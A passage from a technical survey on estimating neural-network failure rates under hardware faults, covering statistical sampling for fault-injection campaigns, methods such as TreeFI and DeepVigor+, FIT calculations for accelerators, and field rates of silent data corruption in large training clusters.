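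The warning about layers is right, but not because of unequal probabilities. With a fixed set of images and a fixed limit, each fault is either critical or not, so the only randomness is in which faults are drawn. Every draw has the same probability p of picking a critical fault, however unevenly those faults are distributed. In the paper's analogy of a seat-belt checkpoint, stopping cars at random would still give the right share for all drivers together, even though younger and older drivers may behave differently.

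The exhaustive results support this. The true failure rates were 1.16% for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2. At a rate of 1.16%, a network-wise sample of 16,625 faults has a margin of about 0.21 percentage points, well below the 1% target, because the sample size was calculated with a pessimistic p of 0.5.

The scheme fails for single layers because small layers receive too few faults. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 27,648 of the 17 million possible faults, so it receives only 27 of the sampled faults. If its failure rate is also 1.16%, there is a 73% chance (0.9884^27) that none of the 27 is critical and the layer appears invulnerable. A single critical fault would give an estimate of 3.7%, more than three times the true rate. The layer-wise scheme avoids this problem by injecting 10,389 faults into this layer, and it would be necessary even if all layers were equally fragile.

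### When failures are rare

A margin of error of 1 percentage point is of little use if the failure rate is much lower than 1%. For an estimate of 0.16%, the interval runs from 0 to 1.16%.

The usual margin is even more misleading if the campaign finds no critical faults at all. The formula for s then gives zero when the experimenter puts in p̂ = 0, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate r could be before finding nothing became unlikely. The probability of no critical fault in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

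r ≈ 3 / n

at 95% confidence. For 16,625 faults, r is about 0.018%. ResNet-20 could therefore still have some 3,100 critical stuck-at faults after a standard campaign that found none. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, an experimenter would need about 300,000 faults without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n.

If the aim is to measure a rare failure rate, the precision depends mainly on the number of critical faults found. With k of them, the margin is about t / √k of the rate itself. A margin of a tenth of the rate at 99% confidence takes about 666 critical faults, and the total number of injections then depends on how rare they are:

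| True failure rate | Critical faults expected in 16,625 | Chance of finding none | Faults needed for a margin of a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 166 | practically 0 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 17 | practically 0 | 665,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.7 | 19% | 6.7 million |
| 0.001% | 0.17 | 85% | 67 million |

### Sampling in stages

Setting p to 0.5 wastes many injections when the true rate is near 1%. In the iterative method of Ruospo and colleagues, the experimenter starts with a small sample, uses the result as a better value of p, and injects more faults until the calculated margin is small enough. In one run on ResNet-20, the first 670 faults gave a failure rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14%. Another 206 reduced the margin to 0.98%, so the campaign stopped after 876 faults. These are the averages over ten runs, at 99% confidence:

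| Target margin | ResNet-20, one step | ResNet-20, iterative | MobileNetV2, one step | MobileNetV2, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16,625 | 980 | 16,639 | 908 |
| 0.1% | 1,517,100 | 69,959 | 1,644,693 | 70,714 |
| 0.01% | 15,567,517 | 5,255,416 | 76,336,021 | 6,931,371 |

Earlier researchers sampled faults in stages on a processor, halving the margin of error each time. The new method instead chooses each margin from the failure rate found so far. It needs fewer stages than halving, but reduces the number of injected faults by only 2% to 13%.

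Sampling in stages helps much less when the population is small and the target margin is very tight. For a margin of 0.01%, MobileNetV2's first layer needed over 99% of its 55,296 possible faults, whether they were sampled in stages or in one step. For its largest layer, with 26 million possible faults, the iterative method needed about 24% of them, compared with 86% in one step. For single layers of ResNet-20 at this margin, the data-aware scheme needed fewer faults in total than the iterative method.

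Stopping as soon as the margin looks small enough can also bias the estimate low, because a run that happens to find few critical faults will have a narrow calculated margin and stop early. At a true rate of 1.16%, reaching a margin of 0.1% should take about 76,000 faults, but the ResNet-20 runs stopped after 69,959 on average. The formula implies that their final estimates averaged about 1.07% or less. This error is within the margin, but in a safety assessment underestimating the rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

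The problem is worse for rare failures. For a target margin of 0.01%, the method begins with a margin of 3%, which takes about 1,850 faults. If the true rate is 0.05%, there is a 40% chance that none of these faults is critical. The calculated margin is then zero and the campaign stops, although the true rate is five times the target margin. An experimenter can avoid this by using the bound for zero failures as the stopping rule.

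### Injecting more faults where they matter

The exhaustive campaigns also show that a uniform sample wastes many injections on bits where faults don't cause wrong predictions. No fault caused a wrong prediction in the lowest 20 of the 32 bits in ResNet-20, or in any of the 23 mantissa bits in MobileNetV2.

Stratified sampling divides the faults into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The overall estimate is again the average of the groups' failure rates, each weighted by the group's share W of all the faults. For a given total number of injections, the error is smallest when the number in each group is proportional to

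W · √( p(1 − p) )

where p is the group's true failure rate. Large groups with uncertain outcomes therefore get the most faults.

Suppose, as a simplification, that all of ResNet-20's critical faults were in the top exponent bit. About 37% of faults in that bit would then have to be critical to produce the overall rate of 1.16%. An experimenter who knew this could inject only into that bit and get the same precision with about one-fiftieth as many faults as uniform sampling. But that campaign could not detect critical faults in any other bit, so in practice every group needs some faults.

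Importance sampling applies this idea to individual faults. Colucci and colleagues use gradients to estimate how strongly each weight, neuron output and bit affects the network's output, then sample the influential ones more often. Up to 59.4% of the faults chosen this way were critical, and reaching this share took fewer than 100 injections. For weights, the share was up to 15 times higher than with uniform sampling. The method did less well on the network VGG11, where a simple rule that favours higher bits beat it, possibly because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, while flipping an exponent bit can change a value enormously.

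This share measures how good the method is at finding critical faults. It is not the network's failure rate. To estimate the failure rate, the experimenter has to correct for the unequal chances:

p̂ = (1 / n) × sum of yᵢ / (N · qᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if the i-th injected fault is critical and 0 if not, and qᵢ is the probability of drawing that fault. In an invented example, 1% of the faults look sensitive and receive half of the injections. Of these, 60% are critical, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The raw share of critical faults is about 30%, but the true failure rate is only 0.7%.

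The correction can make the estimate unstable. In this example, a critical fault from the group that looked harmless counts 99 times as much as one from the sensitive group, so a few such faults can dominate the estimate. A fault with a gradient of zero is never drawn, and no correction can make up for that. Colucci and colleagues let the experimenter mix in uniformly drawn faults, which solves this problem but makes sampling somewhat less efficient.

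### Calculating the effect of most faults

*DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) replaces most injections with calculation. For each chosen neuron and image, it searches for the smallest error in the neuron's output that changes the top prediction. It then calculates, without running the network again, how many of the possible bit flips in the neuron's inputs would produce a larger error. The search takes about 4 to 11 runs per neuron, depending on the network, and covers all the bits of all the inputs. For a weight, the method adds the error to a whole output channel.

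The method saves more time by analysing only 10% of the channels in each layer and a few neurons in each of those channels (ten if the channel has 1,024). It needed 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer runs than data-aware sampling, and took 9 to 46 minutes on a single GPU for each of six image classifiers.

The researchers checked the results for weights against exhaustive injection in 15% of the channels. The average error was between 0.82 and 0.98 percentage points, which they consider acceptable because it is under the common target of 1%. But the overall failure rates they report range from only 1.19% for VGG-16 to 2.76% for MobileNetV2, so an error of almost one point is relatively large. Some of it may cancel out in an average over many channels, but the method counts any error above 1,024 as critical, which can only push the estimate up.

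Analysing only some of the channels adds a further error. It is usually very small, but in the worst of 50 repetitions the estimate for one layer of MobileNetV2 was off by 1.25 points. The researchers did not compare the results for neuron outputs with those from fault injection.

### Grouping values by their response to a flip

The same bit can be harmless in one number and critical in another. In one layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier, flipping a particular exponent bit had no visible effect on accuracy for some ranges of neuron outputs but caused a steep drop for others. *TreeFI* uses these ranges as strata:

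1. Record how often each value occurs in a layer when there are no faults.
2. For each bit position, use a regression tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a range in two, to find intervals in which flipping the bit changes the values by a similar amount. This doesn't require running the network with faults.
3. Convert the average change in each interval into a risk score between 0 and 1. Use the score in place of p in the rule for stratified sampling to decide how many faults each interval gets.
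4. Inject the faults, measure the failure rate in each interval, and weight it by how often those values occur.

The researchers tested the method on ResNet8's neuron outputs, for which they also ran an exhaustive campaign:

| Method | Faults injected | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 9,437,184 | not reported |
| Iterative | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| Data-aware | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
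| *TreeFI* | 34,934 | 28 min |

The average errors of all three sampling methods were within the 1% target, and *TreeFI* was the most accurate in the layers and bits where failures were most common. The iterative method needed the most faults because it injects many into unimportant bits before there is enough data to show that they are unimportant. For other networks, *TreeFI* needed up to 72 times fewer faults than data-aware sampling. The average reduction was 44.9-fold for neuron outputs and 11.2-fold for weights. It was smaller for weights because they vary less.

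Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the weighting in step 4. In another network, applying the same weights to the data-aware results made them match those of *TreeFI*. A sample drawn uniformly from all the values should need very little correction, so the data-aware sample may not have been uniform.

The savings also depend on how the experimenter sets the risk score. For the same target margin on ResNet8, one setting required 100,046 faults and another 34,934. Of 88 combinations of settings, 28 missed the 1% target for at least one bit position in one layer. Every combination in which the risk score rose gradually met the target, and the researchers recommend using one of these. They could check this only on ResNet8, because exhaustive campaigns on the larger networks would have taken too long.

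A 1% target is also easy to meet for most bits. If a bit's true failure rate is 0.5%, an estimate of zero meets the target. An experimenter looking for rare failures would need a much tighter target, and the savings at that level are unknown.

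## How does a campaign's result translate into failures in service?

A campaign estimates the probability that a fault, once it occurs, causes a failure. If 3% of faults are critical, a chip that has one fault a day fails about once a month, while a chip that has one fault a century fails about once in 3,300 years. To calculate a failure rate, an engineer also needs to know how often faults occur, how much hardware they can hit and how long each one lasts.

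The usual unit is the FIT (short for "failures in time"), which is one failure per billion hours of device operation. A single device with a rate of 1 FIT would run for about 114,000 years between failures on average, but a million such devices running day and night would have about nine failures a year. For a chip with several parts, the rates add up:

F = λ₁ · N₁ · P₁ + λ₂ · N₂ · P₂ + …

Here λ is the raw fault rate of one unit of hardware, such as a megabyte of memory, N is the number of units, and P is the probability, measured in the campaign, that a fault causes a failure. Engineers also give λ in FIT, although most of the faults it counts do no harm.

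Suppose a chip's memory and registers both have 600 faults per megabyte in a billion hours. If P is 1% for the memory and 20% for the registers (both invented values), 4 megabytes of memory contribute 24 FIT and 0.1 megabytes of registers contribute 12 FIT. The memory causes more failures, although each fault in it is 20 times less likely to cause one. If the chip goes into an aircraft, where neutrons are far more common, only λ changes and the engineer can reuse the campaign's results.

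### From one flipped bit to 9.5 FIT

The thesis by He works through such a sum for transient faults in NVDLA's flip-flops during inference. As in the training experiments, the method, called FIdelity, first works out which neuron outputs a flipped bit can corrupt. This depends on how the chip reuses the value. For example, NVDLA sends each input to 16 multipliers at once, so a wrong input there spoils 16 outputs, at the same position in 16 neighbouring channels. These are the results for a convolutional layer:

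| What the flip-flop holds | Share of flip-flops | Outputs that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input on its way to the on-chip memory | 8.2% | All that use the input |
| Weight on its way to the on-chip memory | 9.6% | All in one channel |
| Input on its way to the multipliers | 12.5% | 16, in 16 channels |
| Weight on its way to the multipliers | 10.3% | Up to 16, in one channel |
| Running sum or output | 48.2% | 1 |
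| Local control signal | 4.1% | The same as for the data it controls |
| Global control signal | 7.3% | Most or all of the layer |

The program then recomputes the affected outputs with the flipped bit and runs the rest of the network in software. For local control signals, it replaces the output with a random value. It counts every fault in an active global control signal as a failure. This is slightly pessimistic, because about 9.5% of these faults did no harm in circuit simulations. For data flip-flops, the method exactly reproduced the circuit's wrong outputs in all 8,262 cases the researchers compared.

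To calculate a failure rate, FIdelity leaves out the time a flip-flop is idle, for example because the multipliers are waiting for data, and weights each layer by its running time. The probabilities of failure come from 46 million injections into five networks.

At a raw fault rate of 600 FIT per megabyte, the object detector Yolo had a failure rate of 9.5 FIT, with a result counted as wrong if the precision score changed by more than 10%. The published counts add up to about 665,500 flip-flops, or 0.083 megabytes. At the raw rate, these would have about 50 faults in a billion hours, so about one fault in five causes a failure.

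The strictest level of the car industry's safety standard allows less than 10 FIT for all the chips in a self-driving car combined. NVDLA's flip-flops take up about 2% of the chip area, so the thesis allots them the same share of the allowance, or 0.2 FIT. The estimate is almost 50 times as high. Splitting the allowance in proportion to area is only a convention, but no reasonable split would give these flip-flops the 95% they would need.

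The thesis names global control signals as the largest source of failures. This can't be true for Yolo by the thesis's own counts, because 7.3% of 50 faults is only 3.6 FIT. The image classifiers also stayed above 0.2 FIT when the calculation assumed that global control was perfectly protected. Flipping one bit of one value in software gave failure rates up to 25 times lower than FIdelity's.

In a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, 9.5 FIT means three or four wrong results a year, and 0.2 FIT means one in about 14 years. A wrong result need not cause an accident, because most of these faults would spoil a single video frame, which the car's tracking program may filter out.

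### Why detection time matters more than the fault rate

FIT counts events and ignores how long they last. That works for a transient fault in a neuron output, which spoils at most one inference, but a permanent fault continues to spoil results until someone finds it. If it makes a share q of the inputs fail, the expected number of wrong results per billion hours is

λ · q · v · D

where v is the number of inputs per hour and D is the average time in hours until someone removes the fault.

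Suppose a camera system processes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour. All the rates here are invented. Transient neuron faults occur 1,000 times in a billion hours, and 2% of them spoil their image, which makes 20 wrong images. Permanent faults occur only 10 times in a billion hours, but each makes 1% of images fail, or 360 an hour:

| Time until someone removes the permanent fault | Wrong images per billion hours |
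|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 |
| 1 day | 86,400 |
| 30 days | 2.6 million |

If each harmful fault counts as one failure, the transient faults look twice as bad as the permanent ones, at 20 FIT against 10. But the permanent faults produce more wrong images whenever they last longer than 20 seconds. Hardening the network so that permanent faults spoil only 0.5% of images would halve the number of wrong images they cause. Finding these faults within a minute instead of a day would reduce that number by a factor of 1,440.

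The formula also covers flipped bits in stored weights, with D as the average time until the program reloads the weights. If it reloads them at regular intervals, D is half the interval.

Regular tests limit D in the same way, as long as they find the fault. He also developed a self-test for NVDLA that runs small, specially built networks on the chip and compares their outputs with the correct ones. In simulation, it found more than 99.9% of stuck-at faults and took less than 18 milliseconds, while random test programs found less than 80%. Running it once a minute would reduce the number of wrong images caused by permanent faults in the example to about 30, close to the 20 caused by transient faults.

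Real defects can be much harder to find because they cause errors only some of the time. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a GPU at ByteDance that had already produced wrong results in production. They trained a small language model on it 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. If the true chance of an error is 2% per run, an engineer would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

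Some tests never use the circuit or the numbers that trigger the defect, so repeating them doesn't help. According to Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Suppose a daily test finds 40% of faults after half a day on average, and the other 60% stay for a year. The average D is then

0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8,760 ≈ 5,261 hours

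or about seven months. Nearly all of it comes from the faults the test misses, so running the test every hour would change almost nothing.

### Scaling down from high fault rates

Real faults are so rare that experimenters often inject them at thousands or millions of times the natural rate. If the faults act independently and the number per run varies at random around an average of m, the share of failed runs is A = 1 − e^(−m·p), and the probability of failure per fault is

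p = −ln(1 − A) / m

With ten faults per run on average and 40% of runs failing, the chance p that a single fault causes a failure is 5.1%. Multiplying p by the real fault rate gives the failure rate in service. Dividing 40% by 10 would give 4%, which is too low because it ignores runs with more than one harmful fault. The estimate of p becomes unreliable when almost every run fails. If 995 of 1,000 runs fail, p comes out at 53%, but four more failures raise it to 69%. The thesis by He gives an idea of how soon failure rates get that high. When about 10% of a layer's outputs were wrong, the network's final result was correct only about 15% of the time.

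Interactions between faults cause a larger error. Suppose that the chance of failure is 0.001 · m + 0.001 · m², where the second term represents pairs of faults that do harm only together. At m = 10, about 11% of runs fail, or 1.1% per fault. In service, where m might be 0.001, such pairs practically never occur and the failure rate is 0.1% per fault. Scaling down from the high rate would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of 11. Memory with error correction is an extreme case, because it fails only when two flips hit the same word before the system repairs the first. At 1,000 times the natural rate, such pairs are a million times as common.

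The experimenter can check for interactions by lowering the rate and measuring the failures per fault. In this example, the figure falls from 1.1% at m = 10 to 0.6% at m = 5 and 0.2% at m = 1. Once it stops changing, scaling down is safe. If it rises as the rate falls, crowding was hiding failures, as in the Belle II experiments.

Training adds the condition that the network must have recovered from one fault before the next arrives. Stress tests that inject a fault every 100 steps, like those of Altenbernd and colleagues, don't meet this condition if the optimizer needs thousands of steps to return to normal. Injecting only one fault per run avoids the problem. *Evaluating the Impact of SDC on the GMRES Iterative Solver* (2013), which studies a numerical method rather than a neural network, defends this choice because hardware protection makes bit flips rare and nobody had a sound statistical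 model of their rate.

That reasoning suits particle strikes but not defective chips, which produce errors repeatedly. For these, the engineer should estimate how many chips are defective and keep the fault in place throughout each run. But a fault that acts in every operation represents only the worst chips. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU, the share of replays with an error ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

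### How often do chips corrupt data in practice?

Google has published the most direct figures on defective chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres can silently produce wrong results because of manufacturing defects. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine. Checks during real training jobs found that a defective AI accelerator typically produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 45 days, which is far more often than radiation causes errors.

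By these figures, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would contain roughly ten defective ones, which together would produce a wrong output about every four or five days. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption affects its training every one to two weeks. The two rates are reasonably close, given that the clusters may differ in size and that a training team doesn't notice every wrong output.

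Counts from other large training runs also allow estimates per GPU. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report on a recurring job at Meta with about 32,000 GPUs. Lei and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training with a program that checks calculations while the job runs. The last column is calculated from the published figures, with an assumed eight GPUs per server for Salpekar and colleagues:

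| Source | What the operator counted | Number | Per billion GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs | Interruptions from silent corruption | 6 | 280 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption | 37 | 660 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Servers responsible for them | 7 | 125 |
| Lei and colleagues | Confirmed incidents of silent corruption | 18 | 510 |
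| Lei and colleagues | Incidents that visibly disrupted training | 3 | 90 |
| Lei and colleagues | Faulty GPUs | 13 | 370 |

The observed rate can depend as much on how an operator looks for errors as on the hardware. Without its monitoring program, ByteDance would have noticed about three incidents instead of 18. Even 18 may be an undercount, because the program checked only a sample of some calculations, and other tests found one more faulty GPU. The count is also imprecise because it is small. If incidents were independent, 18 would be compatible with a true average between about 11 and 28.

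Interruptions are not independent, because the same hardware fails repeatedly. At Meta, seven faulty servers each interrupted training about five times on average, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. The number of faulty machines therefore measures how often defects arise, while the number of interruptions also depends on how quickly engineers remove the defects.

All 18 incidents at ByteDance came from lasting faults, which produced errors again seconds to days later. This is fairly good evidence that particle strikes are a minor cause there, because the monitoring program could also have caught a one-time error. The 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined are weaker evidence, since a GPU had to fail more than once to count as defective.

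The two ByteDance studies differ on whether memory can cause silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error correction protects memory, but Lei and colleagues traced one case to a flipped bit in GPU memory that error correction had missed. An experimenter therefore can't assume that weights read from protected memory are always correct.

### Fault rates change over time

The formula treats λ as a constant, but for defects it changes over time. ByteDance's monitoring program found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. On Meta's new AMD GPUs, the rate of training failures fell by more than half from its peak as engineers resolved several problems, including silent corruption, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

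New defects also appear with age. Zheng and colleagues found a quarter of their cases before the GPUs went into service, a quarter in the first two months, and 40% only after about a year. The error rate of a defective GPU usually rose after that. But permanent faults in the memory of the Cielo and Jaguar supercomputers became rarer as the machines aged. A rate measured in a fleet's first months can therefore be too high or too low for later use.

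### Crashes are far more common than silent errors

Most published failure rates for training clusters count crashes and other visible failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days in one of Meta's research clusters and 2.34 in another. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 34,000 and 12,000 failures per billion GPU-hours. At the higher rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours on average.

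These rates are at least 18 times as high as any in the table above, but they would be a poor choice of λ for a campaign that flips bits, because many of the failures came from network cables, file systems and drivers. The rate in the first cluster also varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days, and it tended to rise when engineers added a new health check, because they could then see failures they had missed.

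The labels can also mislead. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 6,096 "implicit" failures in three months, and Zheng and colleagues quote this figure alongside other companies' rates of silent corruption. But 5,506 of these failures were jobs that hung and 442 were jobs that slowed down. Only 148 involved "not a number" values, which software can also cause. The company traced four such cases in its largest jobs, and one was due to a programming error.

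An engineer combining a field rate with a campaign must also start both from the same event. A radiation test counts flipped bits, so it fits a campaign that flips bits. Lei and colleagues counted wrong results of whole calculations, such as a matrix multiplication, so the matching campaign corrupts those results. In the gate-level experiments of Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, only about 10% to 19% of faults in the floating-point unit reached its output, and the rest were masked. Multiplying a field rate of wrong results by a failure probability per faulty gate would count this masking twice and make the system look five to ten times safer than it is.
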